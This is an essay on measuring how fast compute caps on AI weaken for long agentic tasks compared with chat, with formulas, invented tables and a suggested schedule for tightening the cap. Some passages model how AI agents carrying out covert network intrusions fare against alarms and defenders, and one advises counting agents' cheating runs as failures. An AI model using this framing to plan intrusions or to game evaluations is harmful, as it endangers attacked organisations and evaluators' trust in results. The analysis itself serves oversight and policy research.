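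The share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident didn't detectably rise between June and September 2026, according to surveys by Epoch AI and Ipsos listed among Epoch AI's data insights. This fits the view that building such attacks isn't the only obstacle to their spread, but the evidence is weak because GLM-5.3 came out only in August and many attacks hit companies rather than individuals.

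### Operations that one alarm can end

Long covert operations are the best case for the hypothesis, and evaluators have measured them least. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent can make a noisy mistake and carry on.

The effect of an alarm can be added to the earlier formula for recoverable errors. As before, u is the share of steps with a mistake and r the share of mistakes the agent recovers from. Let d be the chance that a mistake sets off an alarm that ends the operation. The chance that any one step is fatal is then

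u × (1 − r × (1 − d))

Suppose two models both make mistakes on 5% of steps, but the stronger one recovers from 98% of its mistakes and the weaker one from 90%. These figures are invented.

| | Stronger model succeeds | Weaker model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, no alarms | 82% | 37% |
| 200 steps, 10% of mistakes raise an alarm | 31% | 15% |
| 1,000 steps, no alarms | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 steps, 10% of mistakes raise an alarm | 0.3% | 0.007% |

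Alarms sharply lower both models' success rates, and the stronger model's skill at recovering from mistakes no longer protects it. An intruder has to make few mistakes to begin with. This hurts compressed models like the 4-bit Gemma, whose success rate held up only because it could recover from its extra mistakes. A benchmark without defenders can therefore falsely make a model that needs little compute look almost as dangerous as one that needs much more.

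### Automated AI research

AI research is harder to classify, because nobody can yet measure an erosion rate for the whole job. InnovationEval, a benchmark from Epoch AI, tests whether leading models can automate AI research and development. In October 2026 they could not, so there is no starting point from which to measure erosion.

Some parts of the job have measurable results, such as making a training program run faster. Failed ideas are easy to recognise in this work, so an operator can make up for an unreliable agent with more attempts. But each attempt requires an experiment as well as the agent's inference, and the experiment may use far more compute. If it does, a more efficient agent would reduce only the smaller part of the total. Training a test model isn't inference, so an inference cap might not cover it. Evaluators should report the agent's compute and the experiments' compute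 separately for this kind of work.

CAISI's PortBench is a partial proxy for the engineering side. It requires an agent to rebuild a whole program, and hidden tests check the result. The two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 42% and 44%, while Mythos Preview scored 80%. An operator who wanted automated engineers in mid-2026 would therefore have lost a lot of capability by choosing a cheap model.

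### Many cheap agents or a few strong ones

Under a cap, an operator has to choose between running many agents that each use little compute and running fewer, stronger ones. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run about 30 to 170 million agents at once with frontier models, depending on the model, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running nonstop, the frontier agents would work as many hours a week as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

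The estimate counts hours of activity and doesn't measure what the agents could accomplish. It also covers the whole world's recent chips, whereas a cap would apply to each operator. It can't be converted directly into agents per FLOP/s because it is based on the amount of memory shipped with the chips.

The ratio between models is more useful. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, so each one uses as much memory as roughly 32 to 63 agents on V4 Pro. If the stronger model has a time horizon of 3.1 hours and the weaker one has half that (both figures are illustrative), the constant-error formula implies that the V4 Pro agents complete more tasks in total until the tasks reach 15 to 19 hours. If the weaker model's horizon were only a quarter of the stronger model's, the limit would be five to six hours.

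This calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that someone can pick out the successes. Both assumptions are plausible when agents search many programs for flaws, but neither holds if every copy of the cheap model gets stuck at the same step, as may have happened on AISI's range.

A swarm also loses its advantage when all the attempts hit one defended target. If each attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, 20 attempts on the same network go unnoticed only 36% of the time. If the attempts are spread over 20 networks, each network has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm. Criminals who profit from any victim can use the cheap agents, but a spy who needs to get into one particular organisation has reason to pay for the strong one.

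## Compare the rates and decide what to do with the cap

Gundlach and colleagues came closest to comparing the two erosion rates directly, but they used prices rather than compute and had only 13 price points for their one agent benchmark. A better study would record compute per success on chat, narrow and long agentic tasks, using the same models on the same dates. Each step can go wrong, but the errors can usually be detected in the data.

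### Pick tasks that models can still fail

Epoch AI explains that a benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range, because bad and terrible models both score 0%, and good and excellent models both score 100%. If even the smallest model in the study passes nearly every task, the researcher learns only that the minimum compute needed is below what that model uses. If the largest model fails nearly every task, compute per success can't be measured yet.

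The tasks also have to stay private, since leaked questions let low-compute models score well without gaining the ability. The researcher can check for leaks by writing new tasks of the same kind and seeing whether models do worse on them. The choice of tasks matters even without a leak. When METR (2026) left the public tasks out of its time-horizon test, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop came from removing a few that happened to suit the model.

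The time a task takes a human is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. On a set with only 5- to 25-minute tasks, a small improvement could take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, which would make the compute trend look abrupt. The agentic set should run from about an hour to a full working day. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours.

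Software can check success on METR's standard tasks, and developers can train models on similar tasks by rewarding success automatically. Epoch AI cautions that AI may not have improved as quickly on work that is harder to verify. In November 2026, METR tried some tasks that need judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agentic set without such work would probably overstate the erosion rate for operations that depend on judgement. Including both kinds of task and fitting a separate rate to each would show whether it does.

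### Match the dates and count the operations

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, so the researcher should choose scores that models first reached within the same few months on every set. This usually requires writing much harder chat questions, because models passed most exams long before they could do hours of agent work. New private tasks have no score history, but the researcher can create one by running older open-weight models on them in order of release. If the two rates move closer together when the researcher aligns the series by months since a model first reached the score instead of by calendar date, the scores were badly matched.

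With open-weight models, the researcher can count operations from the number of active parameters and the tokens that each call reads and writes. Dollar costs are a poor substitute. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) reports that costs on a public leaderboard differed from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7. *AstaBench* (2025) partly solves this problem for studies that must include closed models. Its software converts every model's token use into dollars at one frozen set of prices, so a later price cut doesn't look like a gain in efficiency. The frozen prices still include markup, and if it distorts the results, ranking the models by dollars and by FLOP will give different orders.

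Open-weight models also stay available, so a researcher can still run a model from 2025 and reconstruct two years of history in a few weeks. The resulting rates cover only these models. A regulator who wanted the same figures for closed models would have to require their developers to report FLOP per task.

### Tune each model with the tools of its date

A badly configured model uses more compute per success than it needs to. To guard against this, METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the chosen one on a separate test set. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the scaffold strongly affected both accuracy and cost across 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks.

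*AstronOS* (2026) shows why the researcher has to judge a scaffold by compute per success. The study ran ten tasks three times each. Agents that investigated everything from scratch used about 59,000 tokens per attempt and passed 15 of 30 attempts. Agents that received a handoff from the AstronOS software used about 66,000 tokens per attempt, 11% more, but passed 28 of 30. Counting the failed attempts, the handoff took about 70,000 tokens per success, 41% fewer than the roughly 119,000 needed when starting from scratch.

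The erosion rate compares the best methods available at each date, so each model should run in a scaffold from its own time. Running a 2025 model in a 2026 scaffold would make the 2025 compute figure too low and hide part of the year's progress. This would understate progress more for agents than for chatbots, which barely use a scaffold, and make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. The oldest model should also run in a current scaffold, because the difference between its two results shows how much of the progress came from the scaffold.

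A token limit that is too low cuts off runs that would have succeeded with more tokens, and many of the failed runs will stop exactly at the limit. The researcher should try several limits for each model and keep the one with the lowest compute per success. Before calculating anything, they should check the passing runs for cheating and count each cheat as a failure.

### Set three levels of reliability

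For each task set and date, the researcher keeps only the models whose success rate reaches a chosen level. The lowest compute per success among them is F(k, p, t) in the definition of the erosion rate. Without this minimum, a tiny model that passes only the easiest tasks could have the lowest compute per success.

Levels of 50%, 80% and 95% cover different uses. Someone who can test results offline may be satisfied with 50%, while an intruder who gets one chance may need 95%. METR's formula for time horizons shows how demanding that top level is. If h is the 50% horizon and β the steepness with which success declines as tasks get longer, the horizon at success rate p is

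h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of an hour at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% imply a β of 1. With that β, the 95% horizon is a nineteenth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks of up to about 50 minutes. The researcher should measure the 95% horizon on a separate set of shorter tasks instead of reading it off a fitted curve, because METR found that other reasonable curves could double the estimate of a recent model's 80% horizon.

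It also takes many tasks to establish such a high rate. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) notes that a model that passes 20 tasks out of 20 may still have a true success rate of only 86%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%, a model would have to pass 59 tasks without a failure, or 299 to show that the rate is above 99%. METR says it doesn't report 99% horizons partly because that would take many more tasks.

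### Run enough different tasks

If a model succeeds on a share s of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

With 50 tasks and 50% success, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. The true success rate could be anywhere from 36% to 64%, and compute per success is 1.8 times as high at 36% as at 64%. Using 200 tasks cuts the margin to 7 points. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes sweeping conclusions about AI progress drawn from 14 samples, and 14 tasks would leave a margin of 26 points.

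Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones. In *ClawsBench* (2026), the results of repeated runs on one task had a correlation of 0.48. METR saw something similar when GPT-5 attempted tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If c is the correlation and each task has k runs, the runs are worth only

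n × k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

independent ones. Six runs on each of 50 tasks are therefore worth about 88 runs, not 300, and leave a margin of 10 points. The same 300 runs on 300 different tasks would leave less than 6.

The researcher can estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new random samples from the results and recalculates the answer each time. The draws must pick whole tasks, with all their runs, or the margin will come out too narrow. Even then, it can be too narrow when the test set is very small. *DMAIC-Bench* found that with 12 to 15 test cases, a standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value only 91% to 92% of the time. Readers often can't check any of this, because several influential agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and GAIA, were first published without confidence intervals, according to *FlyAOC* (2026).

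The margins of error are widest for the newest models, which regulators most want to know about. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

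### What the runs cost

Chat questions cost almost nothing to run, so nearly the whole budget goes to the agent tasks. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026) lists what it cost in June 2026 to run each of three leading models once through several agent benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 500 | $715 | $760 | $935 |
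| GAIA (general assistant work) | 165 | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bug repair with images) | 517 | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |

Open-weight models are far cheaper to test. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, five runs of all 40 tasks cost $0.78 to $2.98 with open-weight models. The same number of tokens would have cost $12 to $57 at the list prices of Claude models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 a run.

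Suppose the agentic set has 100 tasks and the researcher runs each one three times with ten models. At $1.84 each, the 3,000 runs would cost about $5,500. At $85 each, the cost of a full attempt on AISI's cyber range with an Opus model, they would cost $255,000. At DeepSeek V4 Pro's $1.19, they would cost about $3,600. Later dates should be cheaper because the cost of any fixed level of performance falls over time, but testing the newest models gets more expensive. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* describes both trends.

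Two shortcuts that work for leaderboards could spoil a study of erosion. One is to stop runs early. Shi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict midway through a run whether the agent would succeed or fail, and then stop the run. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed success rates by only one to two points on average. But a run that stops early has no final compute total, which is one of the two measurements the researcher needs. The other shortcut is to run fewer tasks, chosen to keep the ranking of the agents the same. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* found that a sample of medium-difficulty tasks can understate the cost of the full benchmark. Zhu's test without the suspect benchmarks also showed that a correct ranking does not guard against error.

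### Repeat on three or more dates

The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute per success over time:

ln F = a − b × t

The erosion rate is e^b. With three equally spaced dates, the slope depends only on the first and last, and the middle date shows whether the line is straight. The middle date is worth including because progress comes in jumps, and two dates could easily fall on either side of a jump or both miss it. In Zhu's price index, two of the 18 monthly changes accounted for half of the total fall, and starting one month later would have lowered the measured rate from 0.51 to 0.43 a year in logs.

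Using the same tasks for every measurement cancels some of the errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A bias that grew with task length could still distort the trend, and ErnestScribbler had no data to test for one.

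Three points are too few to estimate their scatter, so the researcher has to take the uncertainty at each date from the bootstrap and add an allowance for which models happened to exist. Suppose the ratio of agent to chat compute has a standard error of about 30% at each date. If chat compute falls tenfold a year and agent compute fourfold, three measurements over one year would only just distinguish the rates. Five measurements over two years would put the ratio of the two rates between 1.7 and 3.6, when the true value is 2.5. Epoch AI found in simulations that its index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, could reveal a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two to three months. A comparison based on one or two long-task sets will take much longer.

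### Tell a delay from a slower rate

A lag in agent efficiency doesn't by itself make a cap weaken more slowly for agents than for chatbots. Suppose agent efficiency follows the same path as chat efficiency but six months later, and both improve tenfold a year. On any date, agents need 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as much compute as they would without the delay, but the compute needed for a fixed agent task still falls tenfold a year, as it does for chat.

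| Years from the start | Agents' extra compute: six months behind, same rate | Agents' extra compute: no delay, fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | none |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 | 3.2 times | 16 times |

The two columns cross at a gap of 3.2 after about 15 months, so a researcher who compared chat and agents only then couldn't tell which case was true. Only a gap that widens over time is evidence that the cap weakens more slowly for agents.

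If open-weight models trailed closed ones by seven months in cyber and four in general ability, those lags would also not affect the erosion rate as long as they stayed the same from year to year. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year for chat and fourfold for agents, agents would fall nearly five months further behind chat every year. A steady six-month lag would only let a regulator make the first cut to the cap six months later, or start with a cap about three times higher. The regulator must then tighten the cap at the same pace as for chat.

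### Watch for sudden drops

On long tasks, a compute cap can hold for a year and then weaken a great deal at once. The next table uses invented figures for a 1,000-step task in which a single fatal error ruins the attempt. A strong model makes one such error per 1,000 steps and doesn't improve. A small model uses a tenth of the compute per attempt, and its error rate halves every six months. Compute is measured in attempts by the small model.

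| Month | Small model's fatal errors per 1,000 steps | Its success rate | Its compute per success | Least compute, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | almost 0 | 600 million | 27 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.004% | 23,000 | 27 |
| 12 | 5 | 0.7% | 150 | 27 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 8% | 12 | 12 |
| 24 | 1.25 | 29% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The small model improves at the same pace throughout, but it doesn't reduce the least compute needed for a success until it can get one with less compute than the alternative. The measured erosion rate is therefore 1 in the first year and nearly 8 in the second. A regulator who fitted a line to the first year's data would leave the cap unchanged just before it began to fail. Requiring a minimum success rate would make the least compute drop later and more steeply.

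Relatedly, demand can jump when an agent becomes reliable enough to run unattended. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time needs someone to check its work, but at some higher rate a user may stop checking and run hundreds of copies. Compute per success changes little between those rates, but many more people may be able to use the agent for serious work.

The small model's error rate gives an early warning because it keeps halving at regular intervals even while the success rate is close to zero. Evaluators should therefore record how many steps each small model completes before its first fatal error, as well as whether it finishes the task. In the example, the error rate at month 12 is already within a factor of two of the level at which the small model takes over.

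### From raw results to a schedule

An invented study covers three task sets at three dates. The researcher requires 50% success, which models first reached on all three sets in the same quarter, just before the first date. Each entry below shows FLOP per attempt divided by success rate for the qualifying model that uses the least compute.

| Task set | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Erosion rate |
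|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9.0 × 10^14 ÷ 0.50 = 1.8 × 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^14 ÷ 0.52 = 6.0 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 ÷ 0.55 = 2.0 × 10^14 | 9 |
| Narrow | 2.0 × 10^16 ÷ 0.50 = 4.0 × 10^16 | 7.8 × 10^15 ÷ 0.52 = 1.5 × 10^16 | 3.1 × 10^15 ÷ 0.55 = 5.6 × 10^15 | 7 |
| Agentic | 4.5 × 10^17 ÷ 0.50 = 9.0 × 10^17 | 2.7 × 10^17 ÷ 0.52 = 5.2 × 10^17 | 1.65 × 10^17 ÷ 0.55 = 3.0 × 10^17 | 3 |

At month 0 the researcher also tried a small model that used 3 × 10^16 FLOP per agentic attempt and passed 6 of 100 tasks. Its compute per success, 5 × 10^17 FLOP, is lower than the figure in the table, but it passed only the easiest tasks, so the 50% requirement excludes it.

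An agentic task takes 500 times as much compute as a chat task at month 0, 870 times at month 6 and 1,500 times at month 12. Because the gap widens, agents have a slower rate rather than a delay. If the standard error is 10% for each chat figure and 20% for each agentic one, the chat rate is between 6.8 and 11.9, the agent rate is between 1.7 and 5.2, and the ratio of the chat rate to the agent rate is between 1.6 and 5.6. These rates apply to a cap on operations performed. Under a cap on rated capacity, the regulator would also have to allow for chips that suit agents better. Under such a cap, a hardware gain like the 1.8-fold a year implied by Epoch AI's estimates would raise the agent rate from 3 to 5.4.

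Now let the regulator start from Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s and cut the cap every six months.

| Month | Cap at the agent rate (FLOP/s) | Cap at the chat rate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| 6 | 5.8 × 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^19 |
| 12 | 3.3 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 18 | 1.9 × 10^19 | 3.7 × 10^18 |
| 24 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1.2 × 10^18 |

Even if the agent rate is right, the amount of agent work the cap allows grows 1.7-fold before each cut. A regulator who never wants that amount to exceed its starting level has to make each cut six months early.

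The table below shows what happens when the regulator picks the wrong rate. The middle row uses 5.2, the upper end of the interval for agents.

| Yearly rate the regulator uses | Cap after two years, in H100s | Cap reaches the limit of satellite detection | Agent work allowed after two years, if agents really erode at 3 | The same, if agents really erode at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11,000 | after 25 months | unchanged | 9 times as much |
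| 5.2 | 3,700 | after 17 months | a third | 3 times as much |
| 9 | 1,200 | after 13 months | a ninth | unchanged |

One operator at the cap could initially complete about 9.6 million agentic tasks a day. If the regulator tightens the cap at the chat rate but it really weakens by only a factor of 3 a year for agents, that falls to about 1.1 million after two years. Hospitals, software firms and researchers who use agents would lose eight-ninths of what the law was supposed to leave them, and inspectors would start to lose track of clusters a year sooner. If the regulator tightens at the agent rate but the study was wrong and the cap weakens as fast for agents as for chat, the operator could complete 86 million tasks a day after two years, and some of them might be attacks.

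### Which rate to use

The first argument for tightening the cap at the fastest measured rate is that a regulator can raise a cap that proved too tight, but nobody can undo an attack that a loose cap allowed. Agent rates are also the hardest to measure, and a sudden drop like the one above could make a year of reassuring data useless. Some dangerous work may not follow the agent rate. If building software attacks behaves like a narrow task, a cap meant to limit it has to tighten at 7 in the invented study, even though the cap weakens at 3 for long agentic tasks.

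The main argument for tightening the cap at the agent rate is that the cap exists to limit dangerous agents, so tightening it faster than they improve takes computing power from ordinary users for no gain in safety. Who would lose computing power depends on how the law defines a system. Under Aguirre's strict definition, chat would hardly be affected, and nearly all the losses would fall on large teams of agents doing legitimate work. Under a cap on a whole cluster's rated capacity, everyone using the cluster would share the losses.

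Enforcement is another reason to choose the slower schedule. Once the cap is so low that satellites can't detect clusters just above it, further cuts constrain mainly the companies that obey the law. Lowering the cap at the chat rate would reach that point sooner. This matters less if inspectors can find small clusters by other means.

While the interval is this wide, a reasonable middle course seems to be to start by cutting the cap at the upper end of the agent interval, here a factor of 5.2 a year. The regulator would measure the rate again every six months and make an automatic extra cut if a cheap model's error rate on long tasks neared the point at which it would take over. If the true rate is 3, this leaves ordinary users with only a third of their agent work after two years. Better measurement would reduce that loss. Measuring at five dates over two years, with the same 20% error,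 would narrow the interval to between 2.3 and 3.8. A regulator who used 3.8 could set the two-year cap almost twice as high, which is worth far more to ordinary users than the few thousand dollars that the extra runs would cost with open-weight models. For any danger that a narrow specialist could cause, however, the regulator should use the narrow rate instead of the agent rate.

### Results for and against the hypothesis

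The clearest confirmation would be a gap between agent and chat compute that widens across at least three dates, with the whole interval for the ratio of the two rates above 1. The pattern should hold on more than one set of agentic tasks, with private tasks, matched milestones and scaffolds from each date. It should also hold when people, rather than software, grade the work.

The hypothesis would be wrong if the gap stayed constant or narrowed and the interval was tight enough to rule out a useful difference. An interval of 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio of the rates would be strong evidence against it. An interval of 0.4 to 2.5 also includes 1, but it would be too wide to be evidence either way. If the gap disappeared once the researcher tuned the cheap models' scaffolds properly, the original difference would have come from poor tuning and not from anything about agents.

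Certain results would support the hypothesis for only some dangers. If the gap widened at 95% reliability but not at 50%, a cap would stay effective longer against covert intrusions, which can't tolerate failures, than against attacks that someone can build and test offline. A regulator could use the slower rate for intrusions only if the law treated the two kinds of work separately. With a single cap, the regulator would have to use the faster rate.
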